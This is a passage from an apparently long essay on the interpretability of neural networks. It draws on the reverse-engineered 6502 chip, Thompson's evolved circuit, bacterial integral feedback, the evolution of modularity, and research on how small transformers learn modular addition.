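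Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the failure. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so damage to any of them can have the same effect. They think the damage experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. They also did not look for a hierarchy of parts. Above all, they had deliberately left out any theory of what a processor might contain. If they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

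A successful prediction does not necessarily reveal how a system works. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, describe a Lego robot with two ultrasonic eyes that sent signals to brain cells in a dish. A program steered the robot away from obstacles using the order in which eight of the cells first fired. Marom and colleagues then pretended not to know this and tested whether the information lay in how the total amount of firing rose and fell. About 90% of the time, they could tell from the total alone which eye had sent a signal. Many researchers would have accepted that as the design principle, but the steering program never used the total. An experiment that changed the order of firing without changing the total would have exposed the mistake.

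### Objections to the comparison with brains

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is very different from a brain. Brains evolved, their cells are noisy and of many types, and healthy regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones. But they argue that several of these differences should have made the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, it does the same thing every time, and the experimenters could record and alter everything in it.

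Specialisation is a more serious difference, and Jonas and Kording concede that large mammalian brains are much more specialised than the chip. A processor sends nearly every task through the same few parts, so it is an unusually bad place to look for parts that serve one task. If brain regions are more specialised, damage to them should be more informative. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She correctly finds that those with no picture all have damage to the video card. Her finding would help someone repair a computer, but she still would not know how a video card makes a picture.

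One could also object that good neuroscientists go beyond applying standard methods in sequence. They form a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it and try again. Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive. Their results show that complete data and standard analysis are not enough, but leave open whether a patient researcher would succeed.

### The same chip, from photographs

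Jonas and Kording had a simulation of the chip because other people had recovered its design from the chip itself. The original paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* adds that few people remember exactly what they did on a chip over 30 years earlier.

James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the shapes in each layer. In chips of this type, a transistor forms wherever a strip of one material crosses a strip of another, so software could derive the transistors and wires from the traced shapes. The Visual 6502 website reports that preserving the chip took one person six weeks of spare time, while the simulation code took many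 months. The model worked correctly as soon as the tracing was complete.

One layer was invisible in the photographs, and it contained the evidence for 1,018 further transistors. These transistors, called pull-ups, hold a wire at a high voltage unless something connects it to ground. The team inferred them from the rest of the circuit, because they knew how engineers build logic out of such parts. For example, if a wire has a pull-up and is connected to ground through two transistors in a row, it is low when both transistors are on and high otherwise. Any digital engineer would recognise this as a NAND gate, and would know that NAND gates can be combined to make an adder.

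People could then interpret larger parts of the chip. The NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists an analysis of the decoder and a table that names all 256 instruction codes. Programmers had used the chip for decades, so they already knew what most instructions did and could look for the circuits that carried them out.

The hobbyists succeeded because the chip's designers had used conventions that other engineers share, from the layout of a transistor to the logic of an adder. They did not depend on the designers' memories. More inspection cannot explain their success either, because Jonas and Kording had the same list of transistors and connections and could also record every transistor while the games ran. Neuroscientists have no comparable conventions for brains. Marom and colleagues point out that biologists do not even know in advance which level of organisation to examine, whereas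 somebody studying a chip knows to look for gates.

### Engines that worked before thermodynamics

The builders of early steam engines knew what every part was for, but they had no general theory of how heat produces work. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before the French engineer Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. Engineers made large improvements in the meantime. James Watt realised that Newcomen's engine wasted steam because it cooled and reheated its cylinder on every stroke, so he added a separate chamber in which the steam could condense. To do this he had to understand the engine's mechanism, but not thermodynamics.

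Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat, and argued that the maximum depends only on two temperatures. Later physicists put the result in its modern form. An engine takes in heat Qh from something at temperature Th, turns some of it into work W, and gives the rest, Qc, to something colder at temperature Tc. Energy is conserved, so W = Qh − Qc. The second law of thermodynamics also requires that

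Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th

so the engine has to give up at least Qh × Tc/Th of its heat. The fraction it turns into work therefore obeys

W/Qh ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 K (100 °C) and surroundings at 293 K (20 °C), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, at least 786 must go to the surroundings however well the engineer designs the valves. With steam at 453 K the limit rises to about 35%, which is a good reason to build boilers that can withstand the higher pressure of hotter steam.

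This design principle is very general. It applies to petrol engines and power stations as well as steam engines, and it explains features they share. But a mechanic can't use it to diagnose a fault. If an engine with a maximum efficiency of 21% achieves only 3%, it can be improved, but the cause might be a leaking valve, a badly fitting piston or a dirty boiler. The mechanic would have to examine the engine to find out, and could have repaired it just as well before the principle was published in 1824.

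Simon and colleagues cite steam engines as a precedent for learning mechanics. The builders of steam engines already knew what the parts did, and that knowledge did not come from thermodynamics, so the precedent gives little reason to expect that learning mechanics will show what the parts of a network do.

### Readable weights without a maker

Researchers studying a trained network don't have to guess at missing parts, as Freeth and colleagues did, or infer a layer that the camera could not capture. But they have a much harder time arguing from what a maker would have done. Szigety and Arenas could reasonably assume that nobody builds an elaborate machine to jam after four months. We cannot assume that a puzzling group of weights does something useful, because training can leave behind structures that no longer matter.

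The training recipe partly makes up for this loss because it can suggest what to look for, just as the astronomy suggested which ratios to look for in the gears. But it is usually a much weaker guide. The ancient designer's aims and the limits on tooth counts left only a few possible gear trains for each planet, while a great many arrangements of weights can generally achieve a low training loss.

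Researchers also lack the conventions that made the chip readable. They can borrow ideas from other fields, which has worked for tasks that people or animals also do, such as detecting edges or matching quotation marks. They can sometimes manage without such ideas, as with the detail-and-blur neurons in InceptionV1. It is harder to know how often a network uses a method that researchers would not recognise even when examining it.

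Experiments on neural networks can avoid one of the main problems that Jonas and Kording had, which was that their microprocessor was running whole video games. Researchers can give a network a task as small as closing a quotation mark, as Gao and colleagues did. This isolates one computation, but only if the researchers have already thought of that computation.

A design can be explained even when some of its parts have several uses. Removing the 51-tooth gear from the reconstructed calculator would stop both Venus and Mercury, which might puzzle an experimenter. The planets share the gear because its number of teeth and both planets' numbers of cycles are divisible by 17. There may be equally good reasons for using one neuron in several features of a network, but researchers have to discover them without the help of an inscription.

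An engineer who has learned to recognise a NAND gate can find thousands more in other chips. Researchers who study neural networks have no guarantee that understanding a curve detector will help them with a language model, though if universality holds, they may eventually build up their own conventions from the networks they have already studied.

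## What evolved circuits and organisms show

The hobbyists who decoded the 6502 could rely on engineers' conventions because engineers had designed the chip. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary program to make a circuit that did not follow those conventions. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but at first nobody knew how, which makes it a hard test for the view that people can explain systems produced by search.

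### A circuit without a designer

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a programmable chip, a grid of cells that software can set to perform simple logical operations and pass signals to their neighbours. He allowed the circuit a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose settings take up 1,800 bits. The task is easy with a clock, but he didn't provide one. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the lower tone repeats once a millisecond, a period at least 200,000 times longer.

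The program started with 50 random settings. It loaded each into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the setting by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. It then kept the best setting and bred 49 others from the higher scorers, with two or three random changes in each. The best of the original 50 gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

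Nobody can design a chip by solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Thompson points out that engineers therefore divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact. A logic gate, for example, is physically an amplifier that passes through intermediate voltages when it switches between high and low. Digital designers control when signals can loop back to a gate, so it has time to settle before its inputs change. Thompson's program had no such rule and produced a circuit full of uncontrolled loops.

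### Taking the circuit apart

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson's software fixed the output of one cell at a time and kept it fixed if performance did not suffer. This left 32 cells whose outputs were not fixed. Some of them had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet fixing their outputs made the circuit less reliable.

The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10 °C it had experienced during evolution, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same settings into another part of the chip, the score fell by about 7%.

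Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in more detail. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw a diagram with three parts, A, B and C. A high input breaks all the loops in A and B, because one fixed signal can fix many others. For example, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Everything in A and B stops changing within 20 nanoseconds. C is a loop that holds the output steady.

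They then found that the output changes only when a pulse ends. Pulses last 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. Within 200 nanoseconds after a single pulse ends, the output is correct for a pulse of that length. But the circuit is static during the pulse, so nothing in it seems to measure how long the pulse lasts.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin and saw no activity, and a detector they built on the chip for very brief signals detected none. Simulations never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances. A copy built from separate chips didn't work either.

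They found a better clue in the circuit's ancestry, much as Saphra would expect. In the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. They found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit, and worked out how B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of these oscillations into a steady output. This also explained the grey cells, which lie on or next to the path of these signals and affect their timing. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

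They never found out how the length of a pulse affects the way A starts to oscillate. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a test lasting a few seconds would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell did not understand their circuit's timing mechanism, but they could still judge such a failure highly unlikely because every pulse forces the circuit into a fixed, predictable logical state, so slow drift in its signals cannot build up. This allowed them to give a fairly strong assurance about the circuit, although it did not cover changes in temperature.

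Thompson and Layzell worked out most of how the circuit functions, so it is a poor example of a system with nothing to recover. It does support the sceptics' claim that search can produce systems that lack clean parts, because some cells matter only through side effects that a logic diagram leaves out. But the part they could not explain was a physical property of the chip. A trained network has no equivalent, because its architecture and weights specify the whole computation, and a copy on another computer gives practically the same outputs.

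### A control device in bacteria

In *Book Review* (2019), John Wentworth recalls a talk by a biologist who had shown an evolved circuit to an electrical engineer. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for people to understand. The biologist thought cells had the same problem. Wentworth used to believe this of both cells and neural networks, but changed his mind, partly because of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*.

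How bacteria find food is one of the best examples in this field. *E. coli* swims in runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. Active receptors on the cell cause tumbling, and attractive chemicals make the receptors less active, so a bacterium heading towards food tumbles less and keeps going. If the chemical then stays at its new level, tumbling returns to its original rate. This return, which biologists call adaptation, leaves the bacterium ready to respond to the next change.

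Two enzymes are responsible, as *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2014) describes. One adds methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to inactive receptors and makes them more active. The other removes the tags from active receptors. In a simplified version, let y be the receptors' activity, u the level of the attractant and x the amount of tagging, with

y = x − u

dx/dt = k(y₀ − y)

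Here y₀ is the normal activity and k is a positive number that sets the speed. The system is at rest only when dx/dt = 0, which requires y = y₀ whatever u is. Suppose y₀ = 5 and u = 2, so that x has settled at 7. If u jumps to 4, the activity drops to 3. Then x rises to 9, which returns the activity to 5.

Engineers call this integral feedback because x adds up the error, y₀ − y, over time. Proportional feedback, which responds only to the current error, reduces the effect of u but never eliminates it. If x = 9(y₀ − y), the activity is 4.3 when u = 2 and 4.1 when u = 4, so the change in u has a tenth of the effect it would have without feedback. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that many industrial controllers combine integral and proportional feedback with a third kind, which responds to how fast the error is changing, but only the integral kind removes the error completely.

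The real enzymes don't follow such a simple equation, but adaptation doesn't require it. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2004) explains that tagging slows as activity rises, while tag removal speeds up. The two rates can therefore be equal at only one level of activity. Because the rates depend on activity and not directly on the attractant, the receptors return to that level at any attractant concentration. Changing the amount of an enzyme changes this level, but the receptors still return to it.

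### Why the device has to be there

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, argue that some form of integral feedback is necessary for adaptation that is both perfect and robust, meaning that it survives changes in the cell's own components. A system with one internal quantity x is enough to show why. Let w be a constant disturbance and e the error, which should settle at zero:

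dx/dt = pw − ax

e = cx + qw

The letters a, c, p and q stand for fixed numbers, with a positive so that the system settles down. At rest, x = pw/a, so e = (cp/a + q)w. This is zero for every w only if q = −cp/a. Now define z = −(c/a)x. Its rate of change is

dz/dt = cx − (cp/a)w = cx + qw = e

so z is a running total of the error. Any system of this kind that adapts perfectly must contain such a quantity, whether or not anyone intended it to. Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, give a similar proof for any number of internal quantities and cite a theorem that extends the result to many nonlinear systems.

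This is a design principle in the strict sense, since it applies to both bacteria and factory controllers and explains part of their structure. The proof also identifies a feature that all the solutions share, which Cao and Yamins's argument about hard tasks did not do.

The proof doesn't show where in the cell to look for z. Xiao and Doyle describe a circuit in which a signal triggers the production of two proteins, the second of which destroys the first. The amount of the first protein returns to the same level however strong the signal is. A weighted difference between the two amounts behaves much like a running total of the error, even though the circuit appears to have no feedback. A biologist who examined one protein at a time would miss this total, just as a researcher who examined one neuron at a time would miss a feature spread across many neurons.

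The theorem also assumes perfect adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that this may be extremely rare in living things and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. If so, more designs could have evolved than the proof allows, though perhaps not many more. A computer search of every possible three-enzyme network found only two basic designs that adapted reliably.

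### Patterns in the wiring of cells

*E. coli* makes about 4,500 proteins. About 300 of them, called transcription factors, turn the production of proteins up or down, sometimes including their own production. Alon analysed a map of this control network with 424 nodes and 519 connections, and 40 of the connections lead from a node back to itself. If the connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of doing this, so one would expect only about 1.2 such loops (519/424).

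Another common pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y, and X and Y both control Z. The network has 42 of these, compared with about 1.7 in a random one. Alon calls such overrepresented patterns network motifs and explains their uses. For example, if Z needs both X and Y, and Y takes time to build up, a brief burst of X will not switch Z on, so the loop filters out short disturbances. Wentworth reports that many of these motifs also appear in other biological networks, including networks of neurons.

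Some parts of a cell look wasteful until somebody works out what problem they solve. When a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, binds a molecule, it uses energy on a side reaction and then waits. If the molecule falls off during the wait, the process starts again. Wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones, so the delay reduces the error rate. Researchers have also searched by computer for ways chemical signals could reliably lay out an embryo's body plan. Only a few small regions of the possible settings worked, and they all used a similar mechanism.

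Wentworth concludes that the need to work reliably limits evolution to a handful of designs that people can understand. A commenter on his review raised the main objection, that a textbook naturally contains the mechanisms biologists have managed to understand. Another commenter added that loops and complicated connections are harder to detect, so the known network may look simpler than the real one. Wentworth replied that a mechanism nobody has understood yet may still be understandable, which is true, but the textbook is still a biased sample of biological mechanisms.

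The motif counts show only that the network isn't random, which is also true of a tangled computer program. The case for integral feedback is much stronger because it rests on reasoning that doesn't depend on which mechanisms people chose to study.

### The limits in medicine

Integral feedback also helps explain a disease. Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes the rest of the body use more glucose. When glucose stays too high, the beta cells slowly multiply, and when it stays too low, they slowly die off. The number of beta cells therefore acts as the running total that brings glucose back to its normal level.

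Under this arrangement, a mutant cell that always registered too much glucose would keep multiplying and could take over the tissue. As a defence, beta cells die when glucose is very high. But if glucose actually gets that high, the deaths reduce insulin, which raises glucose further and kills more cells. Wentworth's summary of Alon identifies this vicious circle as type 2 diabetes.

That explains why the body is vulnerable to the disease, but it doesn't tell a doctor which drug will help a particular patient. One reader of Flint's essay on search and design thought that biology makes sense at the scale of organs but becomes very hard to understand when people try to use it, and that medicine is mostly trying things and keeping what seems to help. Another observed that drug development still relies more on search than on design, so doctors often have to try several drugs on each patient.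 These remarks are somewhat too pessimistic, since knowing what insulin does gives doctors a good reason to give it to people who lack it. But they do show that people can know many true principles about a system and still be far from able to repair it.

### When search produces separate parts

Cells also have parts that work fairly independently. For example, biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits to make it follow a different chemical. Designs from evolutionary programs usually lack such modules, and Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) asks why the two kinds of evolution give such different results.

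Nadav Kashtan and Alon proposed an answer in 2005. They evolved networks in a computer and found that networks evolved toward a fixed goal were usually not modular. Even a network that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its score but made it less modular, which is roughly what Flint expects training to do. But when the goal kept changing to a new combination of the same sub-goals, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal. Adapting to a new goal then only required rewiring the connections between modules. According to Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, varying the goals this way can also greatly speed up evolution.

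It is less clear how much of the modularity in nature comes from changing goals. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) tested the idea on real bacteria, and other researchers have cited it as evidence that bacteria in changeable environments have more modular metabolic networks. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) reopened the question. In simulations, changing goals don't always produce modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), simulated hosts had to keep changing in response to parasites, but modularity did not increase under any setting of the model. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) suggests that modules can also arise when goals stay the same, if the same genes have to produce new patterns of activity in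 some conditions while preserving the old ones in others.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler explanation, that connections use up resources. Nerve fibres, for example, take material to build and energy to run. Clune and colleagues evolved networks that took eight pixels as input and had to indicate whether a target pattern appeared on both the left and the right. In half the runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured, less strongly, fewer and shorter connections.

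Clune and colleagues measured modularity with Q, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 in networks evolved with a penalty on connections and 0.18 in those evolved without it. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the others. The networks evolved with the penalty also performed slightly better. When the researchers changed the task to finding a pattern on either side, these networks typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the rest.

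They also found that networks that perform perfectly exist at every level of modularity. A search that rewards only performance therefore doesn't favor modular networks, as Flint argued, but even a modest additional pressure can lead it to them. The same is probably true of gradient descent, since Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in language models with few connections, though they did not measure modularity itself.

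The kind of change a search makes may matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that when goals are modular, mutations that multiply connection strengths by random numbers produce modules, while mutations that add random numbers do not. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero almost unchanged, so weak connections tend to stay weak. Gradient descent adds to each weight, but in the two-weight network described earlier, the product of the weights also hardly grows while it is near zero, so gradient descent may differ less from multiplicative mutation than it appears to.

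Ordinary language-model training resembles evolution under varying goals in that different texts pose different combinations of the same sub-problems. But training mixes these combinations together instead of presenting one goal at a time, so the biological work alone is not enough to reliably predict how modular a language model will be.

### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network with one trained by gradient descent to produce the same output. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took in a pixel's position and output its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next 15, and the networks gradually gained neurons and connections. One line of descent led to a picture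 of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers, started it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match every pixel. It learned to draw an effectively identical skull.

Such networks are unusually easy to inspect, because each neuron's activity across all the pixels forms a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's inner layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues found that varying a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while varying one in the trained network distorted the skull haphazardly.

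Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several separate pieces instead of one, and "entangled" means that functions that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models.

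This would make networks harder to interpret, though not as hard as if there were no mechanism at all. Researchers might have to explain the two halves of the skull separately and would learn little about one from the other. By contrast, one explanation covers all ten of InceptionV1's curve detectors.

When Kumar and colleagues combined the neurons in other ways, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions, the trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. These results weigh against the objection that the trained network's order lies in combinations of neurons, as superposition would suggest. Kumar and colleagues also published every weight variation, which makes it harder to accuse them of cherry-picking.

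A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the trained network saw every pixel it would ever have to draw, so it never had to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued that structure forms in networks that do generalise, and the skull network is not evidence against this. InceptionV1, by contrast, had to recognise objects in new photographs, where curves could appear at any angle.

Picbreeder's search was also unusual because people chose the pictures, and people like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues think that the order in which a network learns things strongly affects how it is organised. They also suggest that searching without a fixed goal may matter more than whether the search uses Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent. As evidence, they cite a 2011 experiment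 in which Woolley and Stanley used the same algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 had separate methods for counting different things. GPT-3 might instead have had one unreliable method that the animals' names disrupted. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but as the skull shows, correct outputs do not prove that a network is well organised inside.

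*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on the hypothesis, makes the more general point that two representations can agree on everything anyone observes and still respond differently to an intervention. Researchers would therefore have to change things inside large models to settle whether the models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues also propose a simpler experiment, in which one network is trained to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on. If symmetry eventually appeared in its inner layers, more data would be at least part of the solution.

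## Whether the training recipe predicts what forms inside a network

If Kumar and colleagues are right that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce disorganised representations, then we can predict something about a network's internal structure from how it was trained. Other researchers have tried to predict much more, including the form of individual neurons. They have made the most progress on modular addition, a task simple enough for mathematicians to analyse in full.

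### How a small transformer adds

Modular addition is addition on a clock with p positions, numbered from 0 to p − 1, where counting past the last position leads back to 0. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113, giving it the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

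The network quickly memorised its examples but did badly on the other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it started getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each input a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. The network then combines the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

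cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is the point for a + b. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

Take 3 + 5 with p = 7 and k = 1. The point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1. The scores for each answer at the three possible frequencies are:

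| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

At any one frequency, some wrong answers score fairly close to the right one. Adding the scores across frequencies separates them. This matters more when p = 113. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

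The explanation passed strict tests. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had slightly hurt performance.

Nobody had predicted this algorithm from the training recipe. The researchers noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, and they worked backwards from that pattern to the algorithm.

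### Why the weights become waves

Later in 2023, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues tried to derive the waves from the way networks are trained, in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. Their argument uses the margin, which for a single sum is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. In the table above, the margin is 0.38 with k = 1 alone and 3.5 with all three frequencies. A dataset's margin is the smallest margin on any example in it.

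A network can raise its margin, the right answer's lead over the others, just by making all its weights larger, so Morwani and colleagues compared networks whose weights have the same total size. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margin, and it often includes a penalty on large weights. If that penalty is very small, the networks with the lowest combined loss and penalty are close to those with the largest margin for the size of their weights.

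They considered a network with one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron has a weight u_a for every possible first number, a weight v_b for every second number and a weight w_c for every answer. It adds this to the score of c:

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

Squaring the sum gives a term 2u_a v_b, which supplies the products that the trigonometric identities need.

Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Let U_j, V_j and W_j be the strengths of the frequency-j waves in the neuron's three lists. If the waves line up as well as possible, the neuron's contribution to the average margin is proportional to

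Σ U_j V_j W_j

and the limit on its size is

Σ (U_j² + V_j² + W_j²) ≤ 1

If the neuron uses only one frequency, each strength can be 1/√3, and the product is about 0.19. If it divides its allowance evenly between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√6, and the two products add to only about 0.14. The best neuron therefore puts its whole allowance into a single frequency.

Morwani and colleagues proved that every neuron in a maximum-margin network of this kind is a pure wave, with the same frequency in all three of its lists. Other networks can get every sum right without such waves, but their margins are smaller. The theorem explains why the neurons take this form and applies to a whole class of networks, so it can reasonably be called a design principle.

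The theorem doesn't fit every network equally well. Its proof requires neurons that square their input and an unusual way of measuring the size of the weights. With a more common type of neuron and the usual penalty, the trained neurons were close to single waves but not exact. Under the theorem, every frequency must also appear, which would mean 56 frequencies for p = 113, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer transformers learn far fewer frequencies than simpler one-layer networks, and that different training settings can lead to different circuits.

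### Which waves form, and when

The margin describes the best possible network, but not how training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how training proceeds in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is nearly inactive, and each slowly turns towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. Eventually one neuron grows quickly and the loss drops. The others then adjust to the error that is left, and the process repeats.

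A test of this on modular addition represented each number by a shifted copy of one pattern, made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network will learn the strongest wave first. It also predicts that the minimum waiting time for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a wave half as strong has a minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal. The trained network learned the three waves in the predicted order, and a simulation based on the theory closely matched its progress.

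When each number is a separate symbol, as in the original experiment, all frequencies are equally strong, and this theory doesn't explain why any of them would be learned first. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. Each neuron begins with a little of every frequency, and the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights outgrows the rest.

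A simplified equation shows why a small lead is enough. Suppose a frequency has the same strength s in all of a neuron's lists of weights, and that the waves already line up. Then

ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay, the rate at which training shrinks all weights. Let C = 1 and ignore the decay for now. A frequency that starts at 0.2 reaches 2.0 by time 4.5, while one that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.18. The first began twice as strong and is now 11 times as strong.

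With decay, a frequency grows only if s is above λ/C. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, saw the effect of this threshold in networks trained on sums with 10% of the answers replaced by random ones. Without decay, the network memorised all the answers, including the wrong ones, and failed on new sums. It solved new sums and ignored the wrong answers when λ was 0.0005, but learned nothing useful when λ was 0.001. The choice of λ therefore determined whether the mechanism formed.

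Wang and colleagues ran simplified equations from the same starting weights as a real network. Among the neurons that developed properly, the equations predicted the final frequency correctly 93% of the time. This prediction is very detailed, but it requires the exact starting weights as well as the training recipe.

The theory can also predict imperfections. He and colleagues calculated the scores from a network with squaring neurons and every frequency equally represented. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, scores 2.5 on a suitable scale. The answers 6 and 3, which are 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 modulo 7, score 0.75, and the rest score −1. Those two score higher than the other wrong answers because squaring u_a + v_b also produces u_a² and v_b², which in effect add each number to itself.

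### Predicting a mechanism before looking

For modular addition, researchers discovered the waves before theorists derived them, so one could reasonably suspect that the theorists found them only because they knew the answer. Wang and colleagues make a version of this criticism of earlier work, which analysed the weights as waves from the outset and so assumed that waves were the right description.

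One analysis starts from the training data. For each first number a, it tabulates how often each second number occurs with each answer. In modular addition, this table shifts every number along by a. Shifting a wave round a circle changes where it starts but not its frequency, so the same waves can describe the tables for every a. Early in training, these tables largely determine how the weights change, so each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

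The same method gives a different prediction for another operation, XOR. The XOR of two numbers, written in binary, has a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6. The patterns that suit XOR, called Hadamard patterns, contain only +1 and −1. Each pattern is based on a chosen set of binary digits, and it assigns +1 to numbers with an even number of 1s in those places and −1 to the rest. If we choose the first and last digits, 5 gets +1, while 3 and 6 get −1. Multiplying the values for 5 and 3 gives the value for 6, and the same rule holds for any two numbers and their XOR.

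Wang and colleagues trained a network on the XOR of numbers from 0 to 63. As predicted, a single Hadamard pattern dominated most of the neurons that grew. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about more general operations also implies these patterns, but under stricter assumptions. The experiment is good evidence that the theory does more than redescribe a known result.

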